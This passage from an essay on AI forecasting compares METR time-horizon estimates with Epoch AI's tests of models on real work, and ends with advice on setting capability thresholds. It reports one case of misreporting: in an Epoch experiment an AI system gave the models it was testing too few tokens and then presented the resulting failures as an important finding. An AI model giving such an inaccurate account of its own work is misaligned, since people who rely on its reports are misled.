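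Close observers have also been too cautious. Cotra predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR, where she now works, had estimated 12 hours for a new model, more than double the previous best, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too low. METR's estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours. In November the figure on METR's new tasks was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, but the comparison is loose because the tasks had changed.

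In August, she graded ten other forecasts for the year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, but video and logistics were roughly on track, and no AI agent was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She noted that she had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which favors AI.

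### The case for listening to them

Most paid work, like planning a wedding, has no answer key. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work, including graphic design, planning research and drafting short articles. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research, models reused existing ideas, stopped at first attempts and chose their own output over better human work.

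An example from the previous round helps explain the low marks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, the units of text they produce, so 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported the failures as an important finding about the models. A capable programmer could make the first mistake, but the second is worse because someone who relied on the report would believe something false.

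Average scores also give a misleading sense of how close a model is to passing. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the items on Epoch AI's marking scheme, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Suppose that a task has ten items, all of them necessary, and a model meets each independently. It completes the whole task

0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1% or 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 14%

of the time. At 95% an item it would complete 60%. Real items aren't independent, and some are harder than others, but the arithmetic explains how scores can rise for a long time before an employer can hand over any work. It also means that the change may be sudden when it comes. In the October round, Fable 5.1 had scored 65%, so if the marking stayed the same, its successor gained 17 points within weeks.

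Epoch AI's result slightly understates what the models can do. Before the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once a model passes it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

METR's newer tests show a similar weakness on work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

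Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with data from inside AI companies. He extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores and got an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September, meaning that the best models should succeed four times in five on tasks of that length. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work, which must have been about 12 minutes. However, the 26.7 hours is Naam's projection, not a METR measurement. The 80% standard is also very sensitive to impossible requests. If a quarter of what employees ask for can't be done, even a perfect model never reaches 80%.

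Skeptics can add that earlier tests, from chess to the Winograd schemas, were poor proxies for the abilities people cared about. Hong and colleagues give reasons to expect the same of current benchmarks, which favor easily graded work and which developers sometimes train models to pass. But this argument also lowers the value of the tests skeptics propose now. Judging systems by real work partly avoids the problem, because an employer who gets an acceptable article has what the employer wanted, however the machine produced it.

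METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks suit someone new to a project, come mostly from software, and have clearer goals than most work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest models "almost" AGI, but only for intellectual tasks on a computer, which he notes are just one part of most people's jobs.

METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible because they mainly affect different estimates. METR's time horizons are a reason to raise P(X) when X has an answer key. Epoch AI's results are a reason to keep P(C | X) low when C is that employers can do without people, and to lower P(X) when X is itself open-ended work. A skeptic's claim that AI will not write a working compiler by 2028 therefore deserves little weight, but there is a much stronger case for the claim that companies will still need most of their researchers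 after it does.

### Writing a threshold that stays informative

A threshold is most useful if its author decides beforehand what crossing it would show. The simplest way is to write down two probabilities for X, as in the example about Brundage's bet, and choose another task if they are nearly equal. The author should also imagine the least impressive way a machine could do X, and change the wording now if they would dismiss that result.

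The task needs a date, a pass mark, test items that no system has seen, a cost limit, and a record of how well current systems do it. The record shows whether systems had already met the threshold when it was set.

The author should state the consequence separately, with its own date and something to count. Where possible, the task should be work that somebody already pays for, because crossing the threshold then matters even if it reveals nothing about minds. If the testers later add harder tasks, they should keep publishing results for the ones that machines have passed.

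Here is an invented threshold that follows these rules. By the end of 2029, an AI system will complete at least 16 of 20 new research assignments from three organizations, for no more than an employee would cost, and managers who don't know who did the work will accept it without changes. The best system in December 2026 completes 2. The skeptic gives the threshold a 30% chance of being met. If it is met, the skeptic is 60% confident that the three organizations will employ at least a quarter fewer junior researchers two years later. An auditor in 2032 could score both forecasts without asking what the skeptic meant.
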